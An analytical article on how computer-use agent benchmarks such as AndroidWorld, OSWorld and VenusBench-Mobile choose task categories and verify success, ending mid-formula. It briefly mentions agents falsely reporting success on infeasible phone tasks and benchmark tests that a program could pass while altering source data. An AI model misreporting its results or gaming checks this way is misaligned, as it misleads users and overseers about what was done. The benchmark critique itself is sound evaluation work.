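# Computer-Use Agent Benchmarks Built from User Intent: How Task Categories Are Made and Checked

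## Why it matters whether a benchmark starts from apps or from users

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out requests on a phone, browser or desktop by reading the screen and then tapping, clicking or typing, much as a person would. Researchers use benchmarks to compare these agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, and the result is usually reported as a success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes.

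How useful a success rate is to a would-be user depends on the tasks behind it. Most benchmark designers have used app-first construction, in which they choose a set of apps and then write tasks that exercise the apps' functions. A newer group prefers intent-first construction, in which they choose categories of user need, such as help in understanding an app, and then find apps in which they can set tasks of each category. Both methods produce a task taxonomy, the set of categories into which a benchmark sorts its tasks. It takes separate evidence to show that a taxonomy reflects what people want from an agent, though readers can easily assume that it does.

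### What happens in a run

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) describes a typical setup for phones. The agent works on an emulator, a program that imitates an Android phone on an ordinary computer. At each step it receives a screenshot and a list of the buttons, text fields and other screen elements, and it returns one action, which can be to tap, long-press, scroll, type, go back or open an app. The emulator performs the action and sends back the new screen. This repeats until the agent reports that the task is finished or infeasible, or until it reaches a step limit, set at about twice the number of steps a person needs. The agent can also return a written answer when the task is to find information.

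Each task consists of a starting state, an instruction and a success check. For a simple task such as sending a text message, a script empties the phone's message database before the run. A program writes the instruction by adding a random number and message to the template "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to". After the run, the program searches the database for a message with that number and text. The agent can take any route through the menus. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of systems that carry out delegated work, cite this check as a case where completion requires a confirmed change on the device.

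### Choosing the apps first

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps. Rawles and colleagues chose the apps by looking at popular categories in app stores, download counts (mostly above a million) and the kinds of app they used themselves. They also required each app to work without a login and keep its data on the device, which probably did more to shape the list. A script can wipe such an app, fill it with known data and read its database after the run. Rawles and colleagues also froze the version of every app and set the clock to the same minute in October 2023 at the start of each task, so that "this week" always covers the same days.

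The drawback of starting from apps is visible in the task counts. A calendar app has 17 tasks, the settings menu 15, a note-taking app 14 and a recipe manager 13, while the web browser and the contacts list have three each. Download figures may justify including an app, but they don't establish how many tasks it should get, and few phone owners probably use recipes four times as often as they browse the web. The login rule alone excludes most banking, shopping and social apps.

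*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a desktop benchmark from the same year, is a mixed case because it started from apps, but many of the requests behind its tasks came from users. Xie and colleagues began with eight applications for the Linux system Ubuntu, among them the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office programs and the image editor GIMP. They chose these for availability, diversity and the strength of their user communities. They then searched forums, tutorials, how-to sites and video tips for what people ask about such programs, and used views and votes to select examples. Thirty of the 369 tasks are deliberately impossible, because real users had asked for features that no longer existed or never had. The web offered too few examples of tasks that span several applications, so Xie and colleagues brainstormed those. They grouped their results by software.

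Reliable scoring takes a lot of work. OSWorld runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can restore to a saved state, and its tasks use 134 separate evaluation functions. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours building it, including roughly two hours per task on the success check alone. Designers therefore have good reason to prefer software whose files a script can read. An outside audit, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), credits AndroidWorld with repeatable resets and with success checks that read the state of the system. It also notes that no automatic procedure confirms that every randomly generated task is feasible, and that only the details inside an instruction vary, such as names, numbers and dates. Changing those details can affect the score, as when one 2024 agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on three random draws, but it never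 changes the kind of request.

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) objects that app-first construction makes apps the target of the evaluation, when an assistant's users care about apps only as a means to something else. An app's list of functions shows what its developers built. It doesn't cover situations where users may not know which app they need, may have to combine two apps, or may first want to find out whether something is possible. An agent could master every function of every app and still handle these situations poorly. The objection identifies what a list of functions leaves out, but it doesn't show how often people make the missing requests.

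One argument for the older method of starting from apps is that an app's functions, unlike users' needs, can be listed in full, and a script can check each one. Neither benchmark tried to cover every function, though. AndroidWorld has a single task for its drawing app, and Xie and colleagues sampled from forums without working through any menu.

The scripts that check an agent's work can pass bad work or fail good work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed OSWorld after a major revision in July 2025 and found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little, but the script accepts any reduction, even to an unusable 10%. In another, the user wants a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of the month, and the script requires a noon pick-up, which the user never mentioned. The same problem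 occurs in software engineering. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) audited 25 tasks of the benchmark APEX-SWE and found 13 in which a program could alter the source data and still pass every test. Anyone who reads the script can find and repair a fault of this kind, but reading it won't reveal that a category of user need was badly chosen.

Hua and colleagues draw on theory from educational testing that helps settle what can be concluded from each kind of benchmark. Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test alone. Michael Kane described the path from a performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs evidence. A high score on AndroidWorld supports the conclusion that an agent can perform the tested functions in the tested apps. Concluding that the agent would serve phone users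 well takes a further inference, which needs evidence from users. This has become pressing as scores have risen. The best agent in the original OSWorld paper completed 12.24% of the tasks; by the time of Epoch AI's review, the leading systems were close to 70%.

### One request, four tasks

Suppose a user wants the photos inside trip.zip, an archive on their phone. ZipXtract, an Android app, can extract them. A benchmark designer could turn this one need into at least four tasks.

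| Type of task | What the user asks | What the success check has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| App function | "In ZipXtract, extract trip.zip into the Downloads folder." | The right files are in Downloads. |
| Vague instruction | "I need the photos from that zip file." | The files are in a reasonable place, or the agent asked a sensible question first. |
| Function assistance | "How do I extract a file with ZipXtract?" | The reply gives steps that work. |
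| Multi-round interaction | "Extract trip.zip", and after the agent has finished, "Put the photos in a folder called Lisbon." | The device matches the second request, and no photo has gone missing on the way. |

Only the first task has a check that a designer can write without deciding what users want or how they behave. A vague instruction leaves out information the agent needs, so the designer has to decide what counts as a reasonable guess and whether asking is better than guessing. In function assistance, the user asks what an app can do or how to do something in it. If the user asks how to extract an archive, an agent that extracts it has done something the user didn't ask for. The outcome of function assistance is text, and designers often give it to a model judge, an AI model that decides whether an answer or a final screen counts as success. In multi-round interaction, the user adds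 to, changes or interrupts the request after the agent has started, so someone or something has to deliver the second message at the right moment. Gong and colleagues use ZipXtract for their own examples of a question about an app and of an instruction that omits the app's name. They treat a follow-up to finished work separately from an interruption halfway through.

All four tasks have the same request topic (what the user wants done), which is getting files out of an archive. They differ in request form (how the user asks), because the user may ask fully, vaguely, mistakenly or in several rounds. Designers who call a benchmark "user-centric" may mean either, and a benchmark can match real requests in one without matching them in the other. For example, it could cover exactly the topics of real requests but word each one as a complete, correct, single instruction. Several of VenusBench-Mobile's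 ten categories, which its designers chose themselves, describe form.

One OSWorld task fits the software it tests but checks for a different kind of response from the one the user requests. Epoch AI quotes its instruction, in which a user complains that Chrome always opens on the same unwanted website, mentions having cleared the cache, and ends with "What should I do?" Read plainly, this is a request for advice, but the task requires the agent to take action, so an agent that only explained the remedy would fail.

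### Four checks on a set of categories

If a taxonomy is meant to describe users, its designers should provide evidence that it does, and that evidence can concern four different properties.

Coverage is the share of real requests that fit somewhere in the taxonomy. To measure it, a researcher needs requests that the designers did not write. Coverage is also easy to inflate, since adding an "other" category raises it to 100%.

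Labelling agreement is how often independent labellers put the same request in the same category. It is hard to achieve when the category is "vague". Two reviewers at Epoch AI looked at an instruction to align the first text box on certain slides to the right, centre or left. One thought it was fatally ambiguous because it could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and because some of the boxes belonged to groups. The other thought the meaning was clear enough to guess, and guessed correctly. Within the team, the people who knew the conventions of slides, images or code best were the least likely to see a fatal ambiguity, so whether a request is labelled "vague" depends partly on who labels it.

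A benchmark is representative to the extent that each category's share of the tasks matches its share of real use. This matters most for the overall success rate, because categories with more tasks count for more in the average. A benchmark built for diagnosis may reasonably include many examples of a rare request, as long as nobody reads the average as a forecast of everyday performance.

The remaining check is whether the categories separate different kinds of failure. App-first categories can help with this. In the original OSWorld results, an agent built on GPT-4 completed 25.6% of tasks in the group covering the browser, media player and email program, but only 3.6% of office tasks, while human success stayed between 70% and 75% in every group. Grouping by software therefore showed a difficulty specific to the agent. The gap in scores does not identify its cause, however, a problem on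 which the later benchmark OSWorld 2.0 offers evidence. Even a narrow category can mix different kinds of difficulty. Rawles and colleagues found that, within what counts as a single task, their agent could add an expense to a budgeting app when the right heading, such as "Housing", was visible, but consistently failed when the heading was "Food", which a user reaches only by scrolling sideways.

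### The precedent of web search

Search-engine researchers faced these questions two decades earlier. Their field had assumed that a person who types a query wants information. *A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002) proposed three classes of query based on the user's purpose. In a navigational search, the user wants to reach a particular site, as when someone types the name of an airline. In an informational search, the user wants to learn something that one or more pages are likely to contain. In a transactional search, the user wants to do something on the web, such as shop or download a file.

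Broder then compared the scheme with two sources of evidence. The first was a pop-up survey on the search engine AltaVista, which asked random visitors from June to November 2001 what they were trying to do. About 10% responded, giving 3,190 valid returns. The second was a set of 400 queries that Broder inspected from AltaVista's log. Survey respondents knew their own purpose, but they chose whether to take part, and under 1% of their queries were sexual, compared with about 12% in the log. The log included everyone's queries, but Broder called inferring the purpose behind a query "usually a wild guess".

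Later researchers kept the scheme's outline but found different proportions. Rose and Levinson (2004), in *Understanding User Goals in Web Search*, labelled queries by hand, replaced the transactional class with a "resource-seeking" one, and concluded that navigational searches were rarer than people generally believed. Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008), in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, wrote a program that sorted 1.5 million queries from the search engine Dogpile. They also labelled 400 of those queries by hand and used the program's errors on them to estimate the corrected share of each class in the whole log.

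| Study and material | Informational | Navigational | Transactional or resource-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broder, survey | about 39% | 24.5% | about 36% |
| Broder, 400 logged queries | 48% | 20% | 30% |
| Rose and Levinson, hand-labelled queries | 62% | 13% | 24% |
| Jansen and colleagues, program | 80.6% | 10.2% | 9.2% |
| Jansen and colleagues, corrected for errors | about 65% | about 15% | about 20% |

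Some of this spread may reflect real differences between search engines, users and years, but much of it comes from method. Rose and Levinson classified only the first query of each session, which Jansen and colleagues suggest may have raised the navigational and resource-seeking shares. By contrast, 85 of the program's 103 mistakes on the hand-labelled sample put a navigational or transactional query under "informational". Jansen and colleagues also misquote the informational share in Broder's survey as about 73%, apparently by counting every search that was not navigational. Broder's own estimate was 39%.

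The scheme was almost certain to cover every query, because both Broder and Jansen's team classed a query as "informational" if it fitted neither of the other classes. Agreement was a harder test, and the program matched the human labels on 74% of the 400 queries. Three raters had first labelled each query separately and then met to settle on one answer, so this figure measures the program against their consensus and doesn't show how often they initially disagreed. Jansen and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of queries could express more than one purpose. For example, someone who types "oreo" may want the biscuit maker's website or information about the biscuit. Careful labelling can't recover a purpose that the words don't contain, so Jansen's team recommends assigning probabilities to such queries instead of a single class.

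The scheme is arguably most useful for telling different kinds of search failure apart. A navigational search usually has one right result, so if a user wants an airline's own site, a page about the airline is a near miss at best. Broder observed that early search engines, which ranked pages mostly by their text, worked mainly for informational searches. Engines began to support navigational searches once they also used the links between pages and the wording of those links. Transactional searches failed for another reason: users' satisfaction depended on prices, speed of service and picture quality, which general search engines usually had no information about. An engineer could act on these distinctions without knowing whether a tenth or a quarter of searches were navigational.

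## VenusBench-Mobile: ten categories chosen by its designers

A team at the Chinese technology company Ant Group released VenusBench-Mobile in 2026. It is the clearest example of a phone benchmark built by starting from user intent. Gong and colleagues call their method top-down because they chose ten categories of user need before writing any tasks.

### Questions, mistakes and changes of mind

Function assistance has three subtypes. In operation explanation, the agent explores an app and reports the steps for a task, such as extracting an archive. In app capability discovery, the user asks whether an app can do something, such as whether the note-taking app Markor can create a file in LaTeX, a typesetting format, and turn it into a PDF. The agent has to look through the app before answering, and the right answer may be no. In interface navigation, the user asks to be taken to a particular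 screen, such as the form for a new weight record in the health tracker Fitbook. The agent should open that screen and leave the user to fill in the form.

In conflict tasks, the instruction doesn't match what is on the phone. One reads "Delete all 3 notes in Algo directory of Markor", but the directory holds four. The agent should notice the mismatch and ask the user what to do. The user may have miscounted and want them all gone, or may have forgotten one worth keeping, so a careless agent could delete a note the user wanted. Another task asks for a black colour theme in a timer app that doesn't offer one, and the agent is expected to explain that black isn't available. The main danger in that task is that the agent falsely reports success.

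A vague instruction may omit more than the app's name. One request in the benchmark reads, in full, "The screen is too dark. I can see nothing." It names neither an action nor a setting, so the agent has to work out that the user wants a brighter display, find the slider and drag it. Gong and colleagues expect agents to fill such gaps by reasoning from what the phone shows and, where it helps, from the user's earlier behaviour.

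Multi-round interaction has two forms. In sequential refinement, the user asks for a change to finished work, for example a new title for a note the agent has created. In mid-execution interruption, the user breaks in while the agent is still working, perhaps to tell it to delete the note it is writing. In one of the longer tasks, which has five rounds, the user asks for four notes, one at a time, and then says "Delete the first two notes."

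That last message is ambiguous. Gong and colleagues mean the first two notes the agent created, and they use the task to test whether the agent remembers earlier rounds. But if the app lists files by name, the top two are the fourth note and the first, and a user looking at that list could mean those instead. The task is therefore vague as well as multi-round, though its designers seem to have intended it only to be multi-round.

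### Moving screens, drawings and long searches

GUI (graphical user interface) state awareness concerns information that appears only while the agent is working. In one task, eight text messages arrive one after another. The agent must check each for four keywords, including "urgent" and "password", and copy the matching messages into a note, in order and with the senders' names. Another task asks the agent to pause an audio recording between 14 and 16 seconds, without saving it. A busy person might want help with the text messages, but the recording task seems useful only for testing whether the agent can do it.

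Visual GUI manipulation covers drawing, marking and editing pictures. An agent may have to draw the letter A, or open a picture of fruit and circle the banana with a red pen. In one task, the agent must use the note-taking app Joplin to draw a rectangle inside a circle, with all four corners exactly on the circle. The agent should leave the finished picture on the screen for the user to see.

In hard GUI browsing, the agent gathers and compares information from videos, PDFs, images, web pages and app screens that have no search function. AndroidWorld also has lookup tasks, but Gong and colleagues designed theirs to involve more material and more comparison. In one, the user wants the cheapest Americano that can arrive within 30 minutes and expects the full names of the shop and the drink. The agent finds the prices in a screenshot of Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery app, saved in the phone's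 photo gallery. The wish for cheap coffee is believable, but a real user would have live prices and a delivery address, and would probably want the agent to place the order.

The Browsecomp-like tasks are modeled on BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark that tests web-research agents with questions that combine several constraints. In one phone task, the agent gets a list of seven apps and must name one that has blue in its icon and no search bar or search button at the top of its opening screen. The answer is Pro Expense, an expense tracker. Someone who has forgotten an app's name might remember a blue icon, but probably not the lack of a search bar. Gong and colleagues present this category as corner cases, whereas they say the earlier categories cover "common user scenarios."

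### Interruptions and repeated runs

The noise resistance category tests whether an agent can handle a disturbance and then finish its task. During the task, a call comes in, the app crashes, an operation fails or an unrelated pop-up covers the screen. The designers adapted the requests from AndroidWorld's existing app-first tasks and added these real-world disturbances.

*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues), a Chinese phone benchmark with 1,080 tasks, also lists random noise among the things earlier benchmarks leave out. Two teams of designers therefore consider noise important, which mildly supports the category but doesn't show how often calls and crashes interrupt an agent's work.

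Stability evaluation reuses existing tasks. Gong and colleagues took 20 and made four more versions of each: one with the instruction in Chinese, one with it reworded in English, one with the phone in dark mode and one on a tablet held sideways. An agent passes only if it completes all five versions, because users will soon stop relying on an agent that completes a request on some days and fails on others. The 80 extra versions are separate from the main set of tasks.

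### From categories to 149 tasks

The team wrote the 149 main tasks by hand across the other nine categories. To save work, it built on AndroidWorld's software and kept all 20 of its apps. It added seven more: two calculators, the phone dialler, a focus timer, a medical record app, Fitbook and the archive tool ZipXtract.

A task's starting state sometimes determines its category. If the script that prepares the phone put three notes in the Algo directory instead of four, the same request would be an ordinary command with nothing to question. A conflict depends on both what the user says and what the phone contains, so a researcher with only a list of real requests couldn't identify the conflicts.

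Some categories needed new software. The team added a mechanism that triggers a disturbance partway through noise-resistance runs, and a way to deliver follow-up messages for multi-round interaction. After each run, either a program inspects the phone's state or a model judge assesses the agent's answer or final screen.

Gong and colleagues reviewed every task's instruction, starting state and success check by hand. Independent reviewers also cross-checked the capability labels, which record the abilities a task demands and at what level. The team reports no similar check on the ten categories, so it is unknown how often labellers would agree on a task's category.

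Starting from user needs changed what agents do in the apps much more than it changed the apps themselves. Gong and colleagues list how many tasks involve each app. The counts add up to 199, presumably because tasks that use several apps are counted more than once, and AndroidWorld's original 20 apps account for 178 of them. Markor has 30 tasks, the file manager and the video player VLC have 22 each, and Pro Expense has 19. The recipe manager has 13, exactly as in AndroidWorld, while the web browser and the text-message app have five each and the dialler has three. These numbers matter less than they would in an app-first benchmark when the app is only a setting, as with the need to have a mistake noticed, which can arise in almost any app. They probably matter more for needs that belong to particular services.

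The benchmark's selection of apps limits which user needs it can test. None of the 27 apps is for shopping, banking, travel or social media. Yet as evidence that people want phone agents, Gong and colleagues cite two commercial systems, ByteDance's Doubao phone and AutoGLM, and the uses they mention are comparing prices across apps and booking travel on several platforms. A task can use a screenshot to simulate part of a price comparison, but booking a trip is much harder to simulate with a note-taking app and a file manager.

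### The evidence for "fundamental user needs"

Gong and colleagues write that, before creating any tasks, they "identify fundamental user needs in mobile environments", and that this produced the ten categories. They don't describe how they identified those needs. Neither the paper nor the slides for its July 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML cite a survey, usage log or interview as a basis for the list. As far as the published account shows, the categories rest on the designers' judgement.

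VenusBench-Mobile gives a short rationale for most of its categories. It says that users often have an incomplete idea of what their apps can do, that they leave out context, and that calls and crashes will inevitably interrupt them. Most of this is easy to believe without a survey, but it doesn't show whether vague instructions make up 2% of requests or 40%. It also doesn't explain why there are ten categories or why these ten were chosen.

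Gong and colleagues sometimes claim more than their rationales support. They say that the benchmark reflects "how mobile assistants are used in practice", and they describe GUI state awareness and visual manipulation as "prevalent real-world user needs". Their argument for the second claim relies on a table comparing the categories in VenusBench-Mobile with those in ten earlier phone benchmarks. None of the ten has tasks in either category, and agents do very badly on both, so Gong and colleagues conclude that earlier designers had overlooked something important.

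An empty column may mean that earlier designers missed a common need, or that they left out a rare one. The table doesn't show which, because it has no information about users. Low scores don't show that a need is common either, since a task can be hard for agents and almost never requested. The table also favours VenusBench-Mobile, because its columns are that benchmark's own ten categories, which guaranteed it a mark in every one. If the columns had been shopping, messaging, travel and banking, the table would have had different gaps, some of them in VenusBench-Mobile.

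The table also hints at a gap in coverage. Four of the earlier benchmarks, AndroidLab, MobileAgentBench, MMBench-GUI and SPA-Bench, contain 724 tasks in total but have no mark in any of the ten columns. If these marks are right, a benchmark can contain hundreds of phone tasks and still not count under any of the ten categories. The most obvious missing category is the plain command, such as texting a named person, where the user clearly asks for something possible and the phone behaves normally. Such requests may well be what people most often want from a phone agent. The noise resistance category includes them, but only with a disturbance added.

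This omission makes sense if VenusBench-Mobile supplements AndroidWorld, which has many plain commands, but it is a serious gap if the ten categories are meant to describe phone use as a whole. The designers could also have gathered some evidence from users, since the categories of one earlier benchmark in the table came from a user questionnaire.

### Several kinds of category in one list

The number of tasks in each category can be inferred from the published success rates. In the conflict category, for example, scores move in steps of about 4.5 percentage points, which is consistent with 22 tasks. The ten categories don't all describe the same sort of thing, so they are grouped below by what they describe.

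| What the category describes | Categories, with number of tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| How the user asks | Function assistance (22), conflict (22), vague instructions (16), multi-round interaction (10) | 70 |
| How much searching and reasoning the task takes | Hard GUI browsing (34), Browsecomp-like (10) | 44 |
| What goes wrong on the phone | Noise resistance (16) | 16 |
| How the screen changes during the task | GUI state awareness (10) | 10 |
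| What kind of action the agent performs | Visual GUI manipulation (9) | 9 |
| Whether the agent succeeds repeatedly | Stability evaluation | 20 of the tasks, in four further versions |

Therefore, 70 of the 149 tasks (47%) concern the form of the request. This count includes function assistance because the user asks about an action instead of asking for it to be done. Function assistance could arguably be excluded, since wanting an explanation is different from wanting the job done. None of the ten categories is an everyday topic such as shopping or messaging, although visual manipulation comes close.

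Categories of different kinds can overlap. Suppose a user asks an agent to find somewhere cheap for dinner, a call interrupts the search, and the user then adds that the place must be near the station. This task involves a vague instruction, noise, browsing and several rounds. To assign it to a single category, a designer must decide which feature matters most, and two designers could easily disagree.

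The paper blurs the boundary between conflict and vague instructions. Gong and colleagues define conflict as covering "conflicts or ambiguities" between an instruction and the phone. They use the request for an unavailable black theme as an example of conflict and then, in their scheme of capability labels, as an example of an ambiguous or vague instruction. The request is clear, but the agent can't fulfil it. The distinction matters because a sensible guess is often the best reply to a vague instruction, whereas a user who asked for black would not welcome a guess at another colour.

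The mixture also means that no single survey or log could support every category. To find out how often people leave out an app's name, a researcher could read a sample of their requests. For conflicts, the researcher would also need to know what was on the phone. The frequency of calls and crashes would have to come from device records, because users don't mention them when they make a request. Test results could show whether Browsecomp-like tasks are difficult, as intended, but only real requests could show whether anyone wants them done. Even with perfect data, the shares of overlapping categories would add up to more than 100%.

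Hard browsing counts for more than three times as much as multi-round interaction in the overall success rate, and Gong and colleagues give no reason drawn from real use for that ratio in the paper. Their slides describe the set as "balanced stress testing". The set is not very balanced, since its categories range from nine tasks to 34, but "stress testing" describes the benchmark better than the claim that it reflects how people use assistants. A stress test can use tasks chosen because agents might fail them, without evidence that people do those tasks often.

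### What designers can see that request logs miss

The best argument for relying on designers' judgement is that people adapt their requests to the assistant they have. Someone whose assistant can only set timers and play music won't ask it to watch incoming messages for anything urgent, so a log of their requests won't show that need, however useful the help would be. Designers can consider what a capable agent should handle and write tasks for it before users learn to ask.

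Users expect some things of an agent that they never ask for, such as carrying on after a phone call or checking that a folder contains three notes before emptying it. Whether such behaviour is worth testing depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as how often the situation arises. An owner may not be able to trust an agent that deletes the wrong note even once in a thousand requests.

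The benchmark *ProactiveMobile* extends this reasoning to agents that anticipate what users need and act without a command. A log of commands can't contain help that comes before any command, so designers have to start from something else.

A designer's judgement can justify adding a category, but other people have little means of checking which categories were forgotten. VenusBench-Mobile has no proactive tasks, as every run begins with an instruction, and it leaves long-term memory for a user's preferences to future work. Someone else using the same kind of judgement could have included both and dropped the Browsecomp-like tasks.

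The defence also doesn't support the claim that certain needs are "prevalent". A need that users haven't yet learned to bring to an agent may be important, but it isn't yet common in the use of agents. Showing that it is common in people's lives would take other evidence, such as watching them use their phones without an agent. Gong and colleagues suggest that language models could eventually simulate users, generating varied instructions, dialogues and disturbances. This would produce many more tasks with little extra work, but without data from real people, the simulated users would still be based on designers' assumptions and models' predictions about what people want.

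## VenusBench-Mobile: what its scores show about the categories

Agents that handle ordinary phone commands well do much worse on VenusBench-Mobile. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives success rates of 8.7%, 16.1% and 21.5% for the three sizes of UI-Venus-1.5, a family of Ant Group agents newer than any in the benchmark's own results. The largest completes 77.6% of AndroidWorld tasks.

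The best score in the VenusBench-Mobile paper is 36.9%, or 55 of the 149 tasks, achieved by two models working together. Google's Gemini-3-Pro chose each action, and UI-Venus-72B, an older Ant Group model, worked out where on the screen to tap. Replacing Gemini-3-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 lowered the score to 26.9%. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1 both date from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are better evidence about the benchmark than about today's agents.

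In particular, the scores may show whether the ten categories separate different kinds of failure, provided that the scoring is reliable.

### How the benchmark decides that a task succeeded

A program scores 59 of the 149 tasks by inspecting the phone's state, and a model judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, scores the other 90. The judge has seven sets of instructions for different kinds of outcome. For most browsing questions, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer and rejects anything extra. If the reference is "Pro Expense", for example, "Expense" passes but "Pro Expense, Markor and Calendar" fails. When the user asks to be taken to a screen, the judge compares the agent's last screenshot with a reference screenshot, ignoring details such as the clock. For drawings, which have no reference picture, it uses the task description and the finished canvas.

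The judge grades all 22 function-assistance tasks. In one, the user asks how to extract files with ZipXtract. The reference answer has four steps: tap the button at the bottom and select "Extract", use "Pick File" to find the archive, use "Extract to" to choose a destination, and tap "Extract". The judge should accept a reply that supports most of these facts and contradicts none of them, and reject one that leaves out something critical. The first two replies below come from Gong and colleagues, and the other two are hypothetical.

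| Reply to the ZipXtract question | Verdict under the rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps, in different words | Pass | It covers the reference answer. |
| "Just open the app and it extracts everything" | Fail | It contradicts the reference and omits the steps. |
| Every step except choosing a destination | Unclear | It covers most of the facts, but the judge must decide whether the omission is critical. |
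| A different route through the menus that also works | Probably fail | It conflicts with the reference, although the user would get the files. |

For a how-to question like this one, the judge receives only the question, the reply and the reference, so it can't check whether another route works in the app. It would also pass an agent that knew the steps from its training and never opened ZipXtract, which a user might not mind. The rule is stricter when the user asks what an app can do. A reply then fails if it mentions any feature missing from the reference, even if the app has that feature and the designers overlooked it. The function-assistance score therefore measures agreement with the designers' answers. Testing whether the replies help would require watching people use them to try to extract a file.

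### Nobody has reported checking this judge against people

Gong and colleagues report no comparison of the judge's verdicts with human ones, even in the appendix with the judge's instructions. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a desktop benchmark, did compare a related judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, with the consensus of two people on 100 tasks. Cohen's kappa for final outcomes was 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most errors arose when a window hid the evidence. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared its judge with four people on 128 phone runs, found a kappa of at least 0.64 with each of them, and re-scored the runs with five other judges.

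These results make it plausible that a Qwen judge is accurate enough, but a judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it is given. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark that also checks whether agents found proper evidence for their answers, the judge agreed with people 58–72% of the time when it worked from raw screenshots and 89–97% of the time when a separate step first extracted the relevant evidence. VenusBench-Mobile's judge usually has an easier task than reading a whole run, since it looks at a short text or one or two images. Even so, WindowsWorld's figures can't replace a check of these seven sets of instructions.

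A further reason to want one is that Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B is also among the agents tested, and UI-Venus-1.5 is built on Qwen3-VL. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of language models choose between pairs of text answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges (7.6 points for Qwen). In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that all twelve image-reading models they tested favoured their own captions, and that Qwen-based models tended to favour one another's.

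Both experiments left the judge plenty of room for subjective judgement. Comparing a reply with a reference answer leaves less, so the effect is probably smaller here. Any favouritism also didn't raise Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's score much, since it completed only 13 tasks. Re-scoring the runs with a judge from another model family would show whether favouritism affected the results.

Scripts also need checking. Gao and colleagues found bugs in the official scoring code of AndroidLab, another phone benchmark. When people verified the results, the largest UI-Venus-1.5 agent's score rose from 52.9% to 68.1%, and the middle-sized agent's rose from 55.1% to 68.1%. Gao and colleagues report no such verification for their VenusBench-Mobile scores.

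### Some categories do separate different failures

The paper gives results as percentages, from which readers can calculate the number of completed tasks. The table shows four of the paper's nine agents and the average for all nine. The Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1 agents use UI-Venus-72B to locate items on the screen.

| Category | Tasks | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.1 | UI-Venus-72B | MAI-UI-8B | Average of nine agents |
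|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function assistance | 22 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 25.3% |
| Conflict | 22 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5.1% |
| Vague instructions | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 23.6% |
| Multi-round interaction | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2% |
| GUI state awareness | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.3% |
| Visual GUI manipulation | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.9% |
| Hard GUI browsing | 34 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 12.4% |
| Noise resistance | 16 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 31.9% |
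| Browsecomp-like | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 14.4% |
| All tasks | 149 | 55 | 40 | 23 | 19 | 14.9% |

These averages differ from the printed ones, which match the averages of the other eight agents and appear to leave out MAI-UI-8B. Including it changes the overall average only slightly from the printed 15.2%. But in GUI state awareness, which has ten tasks, its one success raises the average from the printed 2.5% to 3.3%.

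The averages Gong and colleagues print don't support their claim that GUI state awareness and visual manipulation are the hardest categories, though the claim suits their argument that earlier benchmarks missed important needs. Multi-round interaction ties with state awareness at 2.5%, and conflict averages 4.0%, below visual manipulation's 4.2%. When all nine agents are included, multi-round interaction is the hardest category, with two successes in 90 attempts.

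The most informative contrast is between vague instructions and conflicts. Gemini-3-Pro completed nine of 16 vague tasks but only one of 22 conflict tasks, so it could often work out what a request left unsaid but almost never dealt correctly with a request that didn't fit the phone. This supports keeping the two categories separate, even though the paper doesn't distinguish them clearly.

The agents' instructions may explain part of the gap. To pass a conflict task, an agent must write a reply that explains the problem. The published guidelines for the Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1 planners include an instruction to answer questions before declaring a task complete, but none to write to the user when a command can't be carried out. They also allow a planner to end a run by marking the task "infeasible". A planner that noticed the missing black theme and marked the task infeasible without replying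 would presumably fail, because the judge rejects an empty reply. The scores don't show how often this happened. Adding one line to the guidelines and repeating the 22 tasks would show how much of the weakness comes from the model.

Noise resistance has the highest average score of the categories, even though every task in it includes a disturbance such as a phone call or a crash. The most likely explanation is that its requests come from AndroidWorld and the agents handle plain commands well. UI-Venus-72B completed half of these 16 tasks but only 15 of the other 133. Measuring how much the disturbances lower scores would require running the same tasks without them, and the paper reports no such runs.

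### Five capability labels

Gong and colleagues labeled every task in VenusBench-Mobile with a level for each of five capabilities, and each capability has up to four levels.

| Capability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognise text and icons | Understand the layout | Locate tiny details precisely | Follow a changing screen |
| Understanding | Single operation (no tasks) | Explicit instructions | Several constraints | Vague or ambiguous instructions |
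| Decision | Not applicable | Follow an obvious path | Adapt the plan | Handle conflicts and correct errors |
| Action | Tap or long-press (no tasks) | Scroll and drag | Precise adjustments | Real-time control (no tasks) |
| Memory | Not applicable | Keep the goal in mind | Collect information across screens | Recall earlier requests |

For each capability, the paper combines levels 1 and 2 into a basic tier and levels 3 and 4 into an advanced one. The accuracy for a capability *d* in a tier *t* is

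accuracy(*d*, *t*) = *Y* / *X*

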